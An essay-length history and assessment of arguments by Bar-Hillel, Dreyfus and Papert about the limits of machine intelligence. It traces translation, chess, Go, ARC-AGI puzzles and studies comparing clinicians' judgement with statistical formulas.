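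ALPAC had good evidence about the translation systems of the mid-1960s, but it offered no argument that better ones were impossible, and it admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden success. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day. He had written elsewhere that the machine would first have to "understand" what it was translating.

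### Dreyfus on horse races and context

Dreyfus quoted the box-and-pen example at length and treated it as one case of a general difficulty. His own example was betting on horses. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and Dreyfus granted that a program restricted to these might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. The program can never finish examining every fact that might matter, so it has to leave some out, and it will sometimes miss the decisive one. Picking from the neglected facts at random doesn't help, because nobody can write the list the program would have to pick from.

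Dreyfus argued that people escape the difficulty because they keep countless facts at the margin of awareness without going through them one by one. But a bettor who has never heard about the goldenrod also loses his money. Dreyfus showed that a program cannot take everything into account, but since people can't either, a program can match them if it misses the decisive fact no more often than they do.

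His other general argument is about meaning. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context is made of other words whose meanings also depend on context. People cope by making each meaning only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" means one distance when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and another between scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Dreyfus thought that a digital computer has to make every word definite before it can make any word definite, which is circular.

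The ambiguity of "box" does not prevent a program from choosing a meaning for "pen" in the same sentence. "Box" can mean a container or an evergreen shrub, so with two meanings for "pen" there are four combinations. The program can score all four and keep the best without fixing either word first, much as a student solves two equations with two unknowns. A long text has too many combinations to score them all, but the program can start with provisional meanings and keep revising them.

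### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty related to the one about the horse race, and called it the frame problem. They wanted a program to make plans by proving, from written axioms, that a series of actions would reach a goal. One of their examples was a person who wants to telephone somebody. In simplified form, he has a telephone and a directory, and the program has two axioms:

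- After he looks up a number, he knows it.
- If he knows the number and has a telephone, he can dial.

In an example from McCarthy and Hayes, a man with a telephone looks up a number in the directory. The program could not prove that he can then dial it until they added an axiom stating that he still has the telephone after consulting the directory. With n actions and m facts that might change, a programmer may have to write n × m such axioms. A small world of 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need 100,000 of them, nearly all stating that some action leaves some fact unchanged.

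Logicians later found shorter ways to state what stays the same after an action. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave each fact a single axiom that lists the actions that can change it and lets the fact persist otherwise. In the small world this takes about 1,000 axioms. But somebody must still write the lists, and a telephone can go dead because of a storm, an unpaid bill or a cut cord. Reiter's method did not give a program a way to work out what might matter, which was Dreyfus's question.

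### Entering the facts by hand

In 1984, in Austin, Texas, Douglas Lenat began building something very like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. He named the system Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and employed people to write common-sense facts and rules in a logical language. Oettinger, in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), had praised the book for challenging the idea that "knowledge consists of a large store of neutral data". Cyc tested that idea on a larger scale than anyone had before.

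In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and other assertions, and its staff had spent well over 1,000 person-years on it. The two totals may not count quite the same things, but the job was clearly larger than he had estimated. Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Businesses and government agencies used it for particular tasks, but it did not become able to read ordinary text in general. This doesn't prove that a larger Cyc would fail, but it is the best evidence for Bar-Hillel's position on whether the facts can be written down.

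### Learning the facts from text

In 2011 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of sentences much like Bar-Hillel's. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine must work out what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. Because the two versions differ by a single word, simple counts of which words occur together should not reveal the answer.

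At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, not far above guessing, while people usually score above 90%. By 2019, a neural network trained on text, and then on many thousands of similar questions, scored about 90% on the standard set. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan and colleagues, including two of Levesque's collaborators, conceded that programs had beaten the test but denied that the programs had acquired common sense in doing so. Bar-Hillel's sentence and the standard schemas are also weak tests of new models, because they have appeared in print many times and the answers may have been in a model's training data.

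Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both pictured knowledge of the world as a collection of separate facts that somebody must write down and a program must then search. Large language models don't use such a list. After each prediction in training, an automatic procedure changes the model's weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Sentences about pens in drawers, toys in boxes and toddlers in playpens all push the weights towards values that fit the usual sizes of these things, without anyone entering the fact that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen.

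The trained model also works without searching through facts. It represents each word as a long series of numbers, which at first reflects all the word's uses together. It then adjusts these numbers in many successive layers, using other words in the text (in most current models, the earlier ones). After "toy box", the numbers for "pen" can shift towards the meaning "playpen". No word's meaning has to be fully settled before the others, so Dreyfus's circle does not arise. The calculation for each word also has a fixed length, so the program always finishes it, though it can still leave out the decisive fact, as Dreyfus's bettor can.

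Weaver was therefore partly right about neighbouring words. A machine can use them to settle most ambiguities, provided it has already learned, from an enormous amount of other text, the knowledge that Bar-Hillel said the page leaves out.

Dreyfus thought that learning would not solve the problem. If someone points at a table and says "brown", a child cannot tell whether the word means the colour, the shape or the kind of object. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argued that the child learns the meaning only by sharing some of the teacher's aims and activities. Language models have since learned to use "brown" correctly without sharing anyone's activities. They may not understand the word as a child does, but Bar-Hillel judged machines by the quality of their translations.

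### Machine translation now

Researchers compare translation systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For the general task of 2025, the organisers chose difficult texts because older test sets had become too easy. Professional annotators marked the errors in translations for about half of some thirty language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leaders in most of the pairs they judged, and in several pairs the best system scored at least as well as the human translation. An entry from the Chinese company Tencent had come first in 30 of 31 pairs on automatic scores. These scores are weaker evidence, since developers can tune a system to the scoring program.

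Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator. Unaided machines now meet it for some languages and some kinds of text, so he was wrong to rule this out altogether. Literary translation is harder for them. In a 2025 study, Zhang, Zhao and Eger found that professional translations were better than those of language models, which were more literal and less varied. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

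One of Bar-Hillel's warnings has held up better. Some groups in the 1950s were willing to accept smooth translations that were right about 95% of the time. He thought this was dangerous because readers would have few clues that anything was wrong and might act on a mistake. He preferred clumsy output that left the doubtful choices visible.

Language models write smoothly whether or not they have the facts, and the problem extends beyond translation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors. It gave three different wrong dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. They attribute these errors partly to the training text. Nobody can work out a birthday from general patterns, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model with only this training to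 get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also blame the usual tests, which give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

Systems that learn from text also need enough of it. In the 2025 WMT task, systems did far worse on Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with little written material, than on Czech or Japanese. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have less text to learn from than the major languages had when machine translation began. For many of them, linguists still have to compile dictionaries and collect sentences by hand, as Bar-Hillel's colleagues did for Russian.

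## Whether search and rules can replace expert intuition

Bar-Hillel doubted that a machine could hold enough facts about the world. Dreyfus argued that even a machine that held enough would still have to find the few that mattered. He thought experts did this without going through the alternatives, and that programs for digital computers had no substitute for this ability. In 1965 he looked for this ability in tasks that AI researchers had chosen themselves, such as chess, logic problems and translation.

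### How a chess player finds an undefended rook

His main example is a few sentences Simon had quoted from a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended and thinks there must be a way to exploit this. He then tries out a line of play. If he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and win the rook.

The player ends with what Dreyfus called "counting out", going through moves and replies one at a time. Chess programs did the same, using heuristics to limit the number of moves, and Simon thought that masters had especially good heuristics. Dreyfus was more interested in how the player first noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before a move, and this player still had to count out moves after he noticed the rook. Dreyfus concluded that the player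 could not have found the rook by counting out.

Instead, the player had "zeroed in" on the rook. Dreyfus called this ability fringe consciousness, drawing on what the psychologist William James had called the fringes of consciousness. Someone who notices the ticking of a clock only when it stops must have been hearing it in some way all along. In chess, cues from all over the board can make one part of it look promising or dangerous, although the player considers none of them separately.

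Simon could answer that the player had counted out moves unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should continue until the best move comes to mind, and the player has no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting. If it is inadequate, he argued, doing the same thing consciously should not help.

An undefended rook is a poor example of something hard to find by rule, because a player has at most sixteen pieces and a program can check each one for defenders without trying any moves. Dreyfus had better examples in remarks such as "he looks weak over here", for which nobody had a rule. He also assumes in his dilemma that an unconscious calculation must consist of counting out, but it could be a quick judgement of the current position, which the player then checks by counting out.

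Simon came round to a view similar to Dreyfus's, that a chess master sees things before he calculates. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did hardly any better than the others. His advantage lay in recognising familiar groups of pieces, and Simon estimated that masters know tens of thousands of them. This supports Dreyfus's observation, but it attributes what the master sees to patterns held in memory, which a computer can store too.

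### Telling what matters

Dreyfus thought that programs solving logic problems could not tell the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of the General Problem Solver (GPS) with those of a student working on the same problem, and noted five discrepancies. One rule allowed the solver to infer either A or B from "A and B". The student used both forms at once, while GPS applied them separately. Later the student realised that he should have applied another rule to only one side of an expression, and he went back to correct it. GPS had no way to do this. Newell and Simon thought it needed "a little continuous hindsight", but Dreyfus pointed out that a program that rechecked every past step would soon have far too much to do, whereas the student had known which step to go back to.

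A later version of the program could make plans. Newell, Shaw and Simon divided its twelve logical operators into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones. Turning "P or P" into "P" is essential, but turning "P or Q" into "Q or P" is not. The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the order of the symbols, then used the solution as a plan for the original. Dreyfus objected that Newell, Shaw and Simon had done the insightful part themselves when they sorted the operators. He argued that a program that did the sorting would also need a way to identify the essential operators. If another program provided it, the same problem would arise for that program, and so on without end.

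Dreyfus was right about who deserved credit for the plan, but the series of programs can end. A program can try its operators on many problems and record which lead to solutions, much as Samuel's checkers player adjusted its weights by playing. Learning this way requires a fixed measure of success, and Dreyfus held that people often start without one. Someone may feel vaguely dissatisfied with his job and discover what he wanted only after he has left it.

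Readers rely on what Dreyfus called ambiguity tolerance, which means making each word only as definite as the occasion requires. He thought chess players needed it too. To decide whether a piece is in danger, a program has to consider more than whether an enemy piece attacks it, because the piece may have a defender, or the capture may allow a forced mate. But whether there is a forced mate may depend on which other pieces are in danger. According to Dreyfus, a program with a simple definition of danger will play crudely, and one with a full definition will loop forever without moving. A person stops refining the definition once he can decide what to do.

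He added that people combine all three abilities when they recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one. The two paintings may share no feature that anyone could list.

### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas by how much each depends on these abilities. He named the simplest area after associationism, the old theory that thinking consists of simple links between ideas.

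| Area | What marks it | How people learn it | Examples | Verdict on digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | By repetition | Memory games, mazes, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter but are not explicit | From clear examples | Riddles, ill-defined problems, translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach |
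| Simple formal | Everything is explicit and independent of context | By rule, except for checkers | Noughts and crosses, checkers, simple proofs, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Explicit in principle, but too large to calculate in full | By rule and practice | Chess, go, harder proofs, complex patterns in noise | Programmable to a small extent |

Dreyfus used this table to explain why AI projects tended to start well and then stall. Researchers had succeeded in the associationistic and simple formal areas, and had assumed that the other areas differed only in degree. When they moved on to chess, their programs could not search far enough, so they borrowed methods that people use in everyday life, such as judging a position as a whole. These methods depend on abilities that Dreyfus thought the machine lacked.

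His conclusions applied to digital computers, the only general-purpose machines people then knew how to build. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that a digital computer could therefore, in principle, simulate it by solving the equations of its chemistry. He thought this was hopeless in practice because nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

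But Dreyfus did not rule out another kind of machine, such as an analogue computer, which represents quantities by physical magnitudes like voltage. He quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for a computer whose individual components would not have simple, easily described functions. Such a machine would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Until someone built one, he recommended that people and digital computers work together.

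### Papert's reply

The most detailed answer to Dreyfus came from Papert, a colleague at MIT. In the AI memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) objected to Dreyfus's arguments rather than his conclusions, and especially to the claim that chess and checkers belong in different areas.

Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert showed that this would be impossible even with only five choices at each turn, fewer than the average of about seven in checkers or thirty in chess. Five choices at each of twenty moves give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, lines of play, and a computer that took a millionth of a second for each would need three years to choose one move. Dreyfus may have meant "twenty or fewer", but then the same is true of chess, where a program can also follow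 a few forced lines a long way. Either way, the difference between the games is one of quantity.

Dreyfus had called checkers "completely calculable", and it eventually became so. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after a computation they had begun in 1989. This supports Papert, because what counts as simple depends partly on how powerful computers are.

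Papert thought that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers throughout his argument. Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the field's first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. The early chess programs had also played so few games that Papert was almost sure they were full of bugs. Dreyfus had no way to tell whether a program played badly because of a limit shared by all computers or just because it lacked knowledge.

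Papert also accused Dreyfus of measuring machines against a superhuman person in the horse race example. He called another of Dreyfus's mistakes the "unthinkable fallacy", which is declaring a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out. The loop in the definition of danger was an example. Programmers often define a thing in terms of itself. They can define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 as 1. The factorial of 3 is then 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. The process ends because each step refers to a smaller number until it reaches 0. In the same way, a program can define danger now in terms of danger one move later, and stop after a few moves.

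Dreyfus also argued that a digital computer can handle only definite information. Papert called this a pun on the word "definite". In "x + y = 101", x is a definite symbol that stands for an indefinite number, and a program can work with the symbol without determining the number.

Two of Papert's replies to Dreyfus concerned vision. People see two equal lines as unequal when one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards, and Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the lines point by point would perceive them as equal. Papert knew of real programs that erred in the same direction as people, because they had to look at the space around a line to identify it, and this affected the result. Another program, by Adolfo Guzman, worked out which surfaces in a drawing of piled-up blocks belonged to the same block. It interpreted the whole scene by combining clues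 that were each ambiguous, such as one edge running into another.

His best argument was an imaginary case in which a sealed computer sorts cubes into two stacks and an observer tries to state its criterion. The observer soon has a rough description but may never find the exact one, and might conclude that no program could do what the machine does. People are in a similar position when they try to say how they recognise a face. Their failure to state a rule therefore doesn't show that a computer could not recognise faces.

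Papert showed that Dreyfus had not proved his case, but Papert himself had no program that could reliably translate ordinary language or recognise faces. He accepted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, and said only that Dreyfus had not explained why it was hard.

### The game against MacHack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper as its only comment: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

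Papert thought MacHack's success at chess left Dreyfus with two bad answers. Dreyfus could say that MacHack was insignificant because it was no world champion and did not think like a person. But AI researchers also aimed at ordinary competence, so he would then have no grounds for calling them deluded. Or he could admit that he had been wrong about chess, but then he would have to explain why anyone should trust the same method of argument about translation or vision.

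In his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur" and suggested that researchers had produced a competent chess program because he had embarrassed them. MacHack had won a few tournament games, but it had lost every tournament game in the previous two years and seemed to have stopped improving. Dreyfus rated it a class C amateur at best, far below a master.

Dreyfus was right that his 1965 statement was about the chess programs of the time. His table also allowed computers some success at chess, so losing one game to a program did not refute it. The game also did not test whether a program could replace an expert's intuition, since neither player was an expert.

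### The four assumptions and the body

In the same book, Dreyfus asked why researchers remained so confident when their results kept falling short. He thought they relied on four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on-off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules.
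- The epistemological assumption is that whatever people understand can be expressed in logical relations, whether or not anyone follows them as rules.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each independent of the others and of any situation.

He treated the biological assumption as a question for brain science, and thought the evidence was already against it. Nerve cells fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but information may lie in their rate, which varies continuously.

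The psychological and epistemological assumptions are easy to confuse. In 1965 Dreyfus compared the brain to a solution of charged particles settling into equilibrium. A scientist can describe the process with equations and solve them on a computer, but the liquid itself does not solve them. Similarly, a formula might describe a chess master's play even if he does not follow one.

Dreyfus rejected the ontological assumption, arguing that facts have no fixed meaning outside a situation. A knife means different things at dinner, in an operating theatre and in a fight. A program has to recognise the situation to know what the knife means, but it must recognise the situation from objects such as the knife. It could use a wider situation to identify the narrower one, but then it would have to identify the wider one too. Dreyfus said that in practice programmers stopped this regress by using their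 own sense of what usually matters to people.

He argued that people do not have this difficulty because they never begin from meaningless facts. They carry their situation over from the moment before, and their bodies and needs determine what stands out in it. These needs are not fixed, since cultures interpret them differently and people discover some only by satisfying them. He did not rule out an artificial agent, provided that engineers built it from components sufficiently like those of a human being.

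He also considered a computer that started like a child and gradually learned. He wrote that this was beyond the techniques of the time, and he doubted it would help because learning seemed to require the same abilities as adult intelligence.

One of Dreyfus's claims about bodies was easy to test. In a 1967 article, he doubted that a digital computer could calculate fast enough to move a mechanical arm for table tennis. Papert, who said he had started the story of a ping-pong robot as a joke, replied that speed was a routine engineering problem. MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block because the researchers had chosen a slow camera that was convenient for experiments. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that a computer-controlled arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

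That settles the question of speed. It is harder to use a robot arm to test Dreyfus's deeper claim that a system without human needs cannot tell what matters, because the engineers had already decided that the arm should return the ball.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

In May 1997, nearly thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 126 million positions a second on average. It scored them with a formula like the one Samuel had used for checkers, but much larger, with about 8,000 features of the board. Its programmers set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

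Dreyfus had written that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, which turned out to be wrong in practice for chess. He had also asked whether computers might be fast enough to "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant methods, and said that only experiment could decide. In chess, computers were fast enough. But Deep Blue does not refute his description of how people play, because a machine that examines 20 billion positions has less need to know where to look than a person who examines fewer than 100.

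This approach worked poorly for Go. A position often has more than 200 legal moves, and nobody had found a good scoring formula, because the value of a stone depends on stones all over the board. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its programmers had trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong players, using about 30 million positions from their games, and another to estimate who would win from a given position.

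The following year DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned go, chess and the Japanese game of shogi without any human games. Its programmers gave it only the rules, and it improved by playing itself:

1. A neural network takes in the whole board. It gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game.
2. A search looks ahead, mostly along the moves that the network rates highly, and chooses a move.
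3. After the game, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights. Its probabilities move closer to the choices of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 in a match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

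Deep Blue showed that a computer could win at chess without much intuition, but AlphaZero's network does roughly what Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do. Before the program starts counting through moves, the network picks out a few promising ones from the whole position, and nobody can list the cues it uses. It needs no definition of danger, since it learns from the results of games which arrangements of pieces matter. The regress of planning programs does not arise either, because winning and losing provide a fixed measure of success.

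AlphaZero still examines about ten million positions in three minutes, so its strength might come mainly from counting out. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play without searching. They trained it on positions from ten million games, which Stockfish had scored using search. In fast online games against people, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, without trying out sequences of moves during play.

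Even a single pass through a network may include some looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues studied another chess network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In positions with a forced sequence, they could often predict from the network's internal numbers which move it would choose on its next turn, before the moves in between had been played. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe that unconscious counting lay behind a player's first impression. The experiment makes that idea more plausible, though it doesn't show that people count this way.

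### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Because chess and go have fixed rules and a fixed aim, they are a weak test of the insight into new problems that Dreyfus thought GPS lacked. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019, is a better test. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule may depend on colour, position, shape or number, and the solver must work out which of these matter. AI systems scored a few per cent at first, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached about 77% by February 2026.

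The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, are small games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person. People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored about 0.5% at release, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published two results for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each result used a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information in front of the model during a long game. Both results date from the same day, so the gap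 does not reflect progress over time.

The lower score is the one to compare with earlier models, and it is already strong evidence against the claim that digital computers cannot find what matters in an unfamiliar problem. The higher score raises Dreyfus's question about GPS of how much people had contributed before the program started. OpenAI's engineers contributed much less than Newell, Shaw and Simon did when they sorted the operators of a known problem, but the engineers' methods account for more than a third of the higher score. Every game also has a hidden aim that its designers chose, while a person who doesn't yet know what he wants from a new job has no existing aim to discover.

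### Neural networks on digital computers

Read literally, Dreyfus's 1965 paper ruled out AlphaZero and large language models, which run on digital hardware. He put translating ordinary language in the non-formal area, where his table listed no kind of program, but digital computers now translate some texts as well as professional translators do.

Neural networks can also be read as Dreyfus's exception. Rosenblatt's perceptrons already existed, and in 1972 Dreyfus noted that a program could simulate such a network but would be "in no sense a heuristic program". Modern networks also fit Shannon's description of a new kind of computer, since a single weight seldom has a function that anyone can easily describe. In his table, Dreyfus wrote that people learn non-formal activities from examples, as networks do. On this reading, he was right that written rules would not be enough, and the digital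 computer merely simulates a different sort of machine.

On the second reading, his argument about rules is defensible, but his claim about computers still is not. He expected simulating a brain to take far too long because he was thinking of its chemistry, nearly all of which neural networks leave out. He also believed that a digital computer could not deal with anything vague because it works with definite symbols. This does not follow, as Papert's remark about x shows. The numbers in AlphaZero's network are all exact, but they can represent something vague, such as a position being slightly better for White.

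Dreyfus later took neural networks seriously but did not accept that they had solved the problem. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, welcomed them as a sign that a system could behave intelligently without a theory of the world. But they doubted that networks would generalise as people do, because any set of examples fits many different patterns and a network may learn one that no person would choose. They thought a network might need a brain-like structure, human needs and a human body to judge similarity as people do.

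Evidence from go supports this worry. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which uses AlphaZero's methods and plays better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It usually won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help.

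## How human judgement fared against formulas and diagnostic programs

Dreyfus and Papert mostly used chess to argue about expert intuition, and the result of a chess game shows who played better. Psychologists had meanwhile been testing expert intuition in work where experts seldom learn whether they were right, such as judging from a questionnaire whether a patient is psychotic.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a person. The clinician weighs the facts in his head, while the formula combines them in a fixed way worked out from earlier cases. In all but one of the roughly twenty comparisons Meehl found, the formula did as well as the clinician or better.

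Meehl was a psychotherapist, and he wrote that observing his own mind at work had helped convince him that clinicians have certain unique abilities. He asked whether clinicians or formulas should combine the facts, and people still had to notice those facts. In one comparison, an equation clearly predicted the results of shock therapy better than the psychiatric staff did, but the "facts" in the equation were rather vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form.

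### A formula that imitates the judge

Deriving a formula from past cases requires knowing how they ended, but a psychologist who takes calls at a suicide prevention centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed improving such a person's predictions without outcome data by replacing him with a formula that imitates him.

The judge first rates many cases, each described by the same few numbers, called cues. Linear regression then finds the cue weights that bring the weighted sum closest to his ratings.

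Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives an example of two applicants to a graduate school. One has a test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 and have grades between 3.0 and 4.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first applicant therefore has 0.83 for the test and 0.30 for grades, and the second has 0.60 and 0.70. Suppose a professor has marked hundreds of earlier applicants out of ten, and the formula closest to his marks is

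mark = 3 + 4 × test + 2 × grades

The first applicant gets 3 + 3.3 + 0.6 = 6.9, and the second gets 3 + 2.4 + 1.4 = 6.8. The professor might give the first applicant a 6 when he is tired and an 8 on a good morning, but the formula always gives 6.9. However, the formula leaves out any part of his thinking that isn't a weighted sum, such as a rule that good grades count only when the test score is respectable.

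Goldberg tested which of these effects matters more on data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had studied eleven questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic (as opposed to neurotic) each patient seemed. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between these ratings and the patients' recorded diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The average clinician reached 0.28 and the average model 0.31. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the person it imitated. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

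An equation separates the gain from the loss:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings. G measures the agreement between those two sums. C shows whether the judge's departures from his own formula contain real information about the patients. The model's accuracy is G × Rₑ.

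Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model's correlation with the outcome was therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency reduced the judge's correlation to 77% of this, or 0.24, and his departures from the formula added back about 0.05. Those departures contained some insight, but not enough to make up for the inconsistency.

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings reached 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Random errors mostly cancel out when 29 people's ratings are averaged, so the model had little random error left to remove. But few hospitals can have 29 clinicians rate every patient.

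### Why crude weights do well

Goldberg's result suggests that the clinicians had sound principles and applied them unevenly. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan checked this by drawing the weights at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that good grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes reported these correlations with the right answers:

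| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
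| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both. Most of the benefit of imitating a judge therefore came from applying a formula consistently, with each cue counted in the right direction. In the ellipse experiment, people learned to estimate the values of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The true rule multiplied these cues in pairs, but a simple sum of the cues came very close to it.

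The sizes of the weights matter less than people might expect. If two unrelated cues, X and Y, each have a variance of 1, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y each have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4. Their correlation is therefore 4/5, or 0.8, even though they reverse the cues' importance. A change of weights can still decide a close case. If the test and grades both have a weight of 3, the two graduate applicants get 6.4 and 6.9, and the second now ranks higher. Over many applicants, though, the rankings will be similar. Regression weights also reflect chance patterns in the cases used to calculate them. Dawes thought they might need 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights.

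Dawes still thought experts were useful. Like Dreyfus, he thought expertise lay in knowing what to look at, and he too mentioned chess masters. But he and Corrigan wrote that one has to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and Dawes thought experts were less good at the adding. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recording certain features and then rating the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did.

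In the one published exception that Dawes knew of, 43 bank loan officers had to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of their judgement were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial figures, whose distributions were very lopsided, and found that 72% of the new models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone gave the right prediction for 80% of the firms.

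### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients they rated, but doctors examined the patients in a study at the General Infirmary in Leeds. In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues tested a diagnostic program there on 304 people who arrived with acute abdominal pain over eleven months. A registrar, a doctor in specialist training, examined each patient, and the researchers entered his findings into a computer. They kept the program's answer from the doctors treating the patient. Later they compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final diagnosis, which surgeons usually made by operating.

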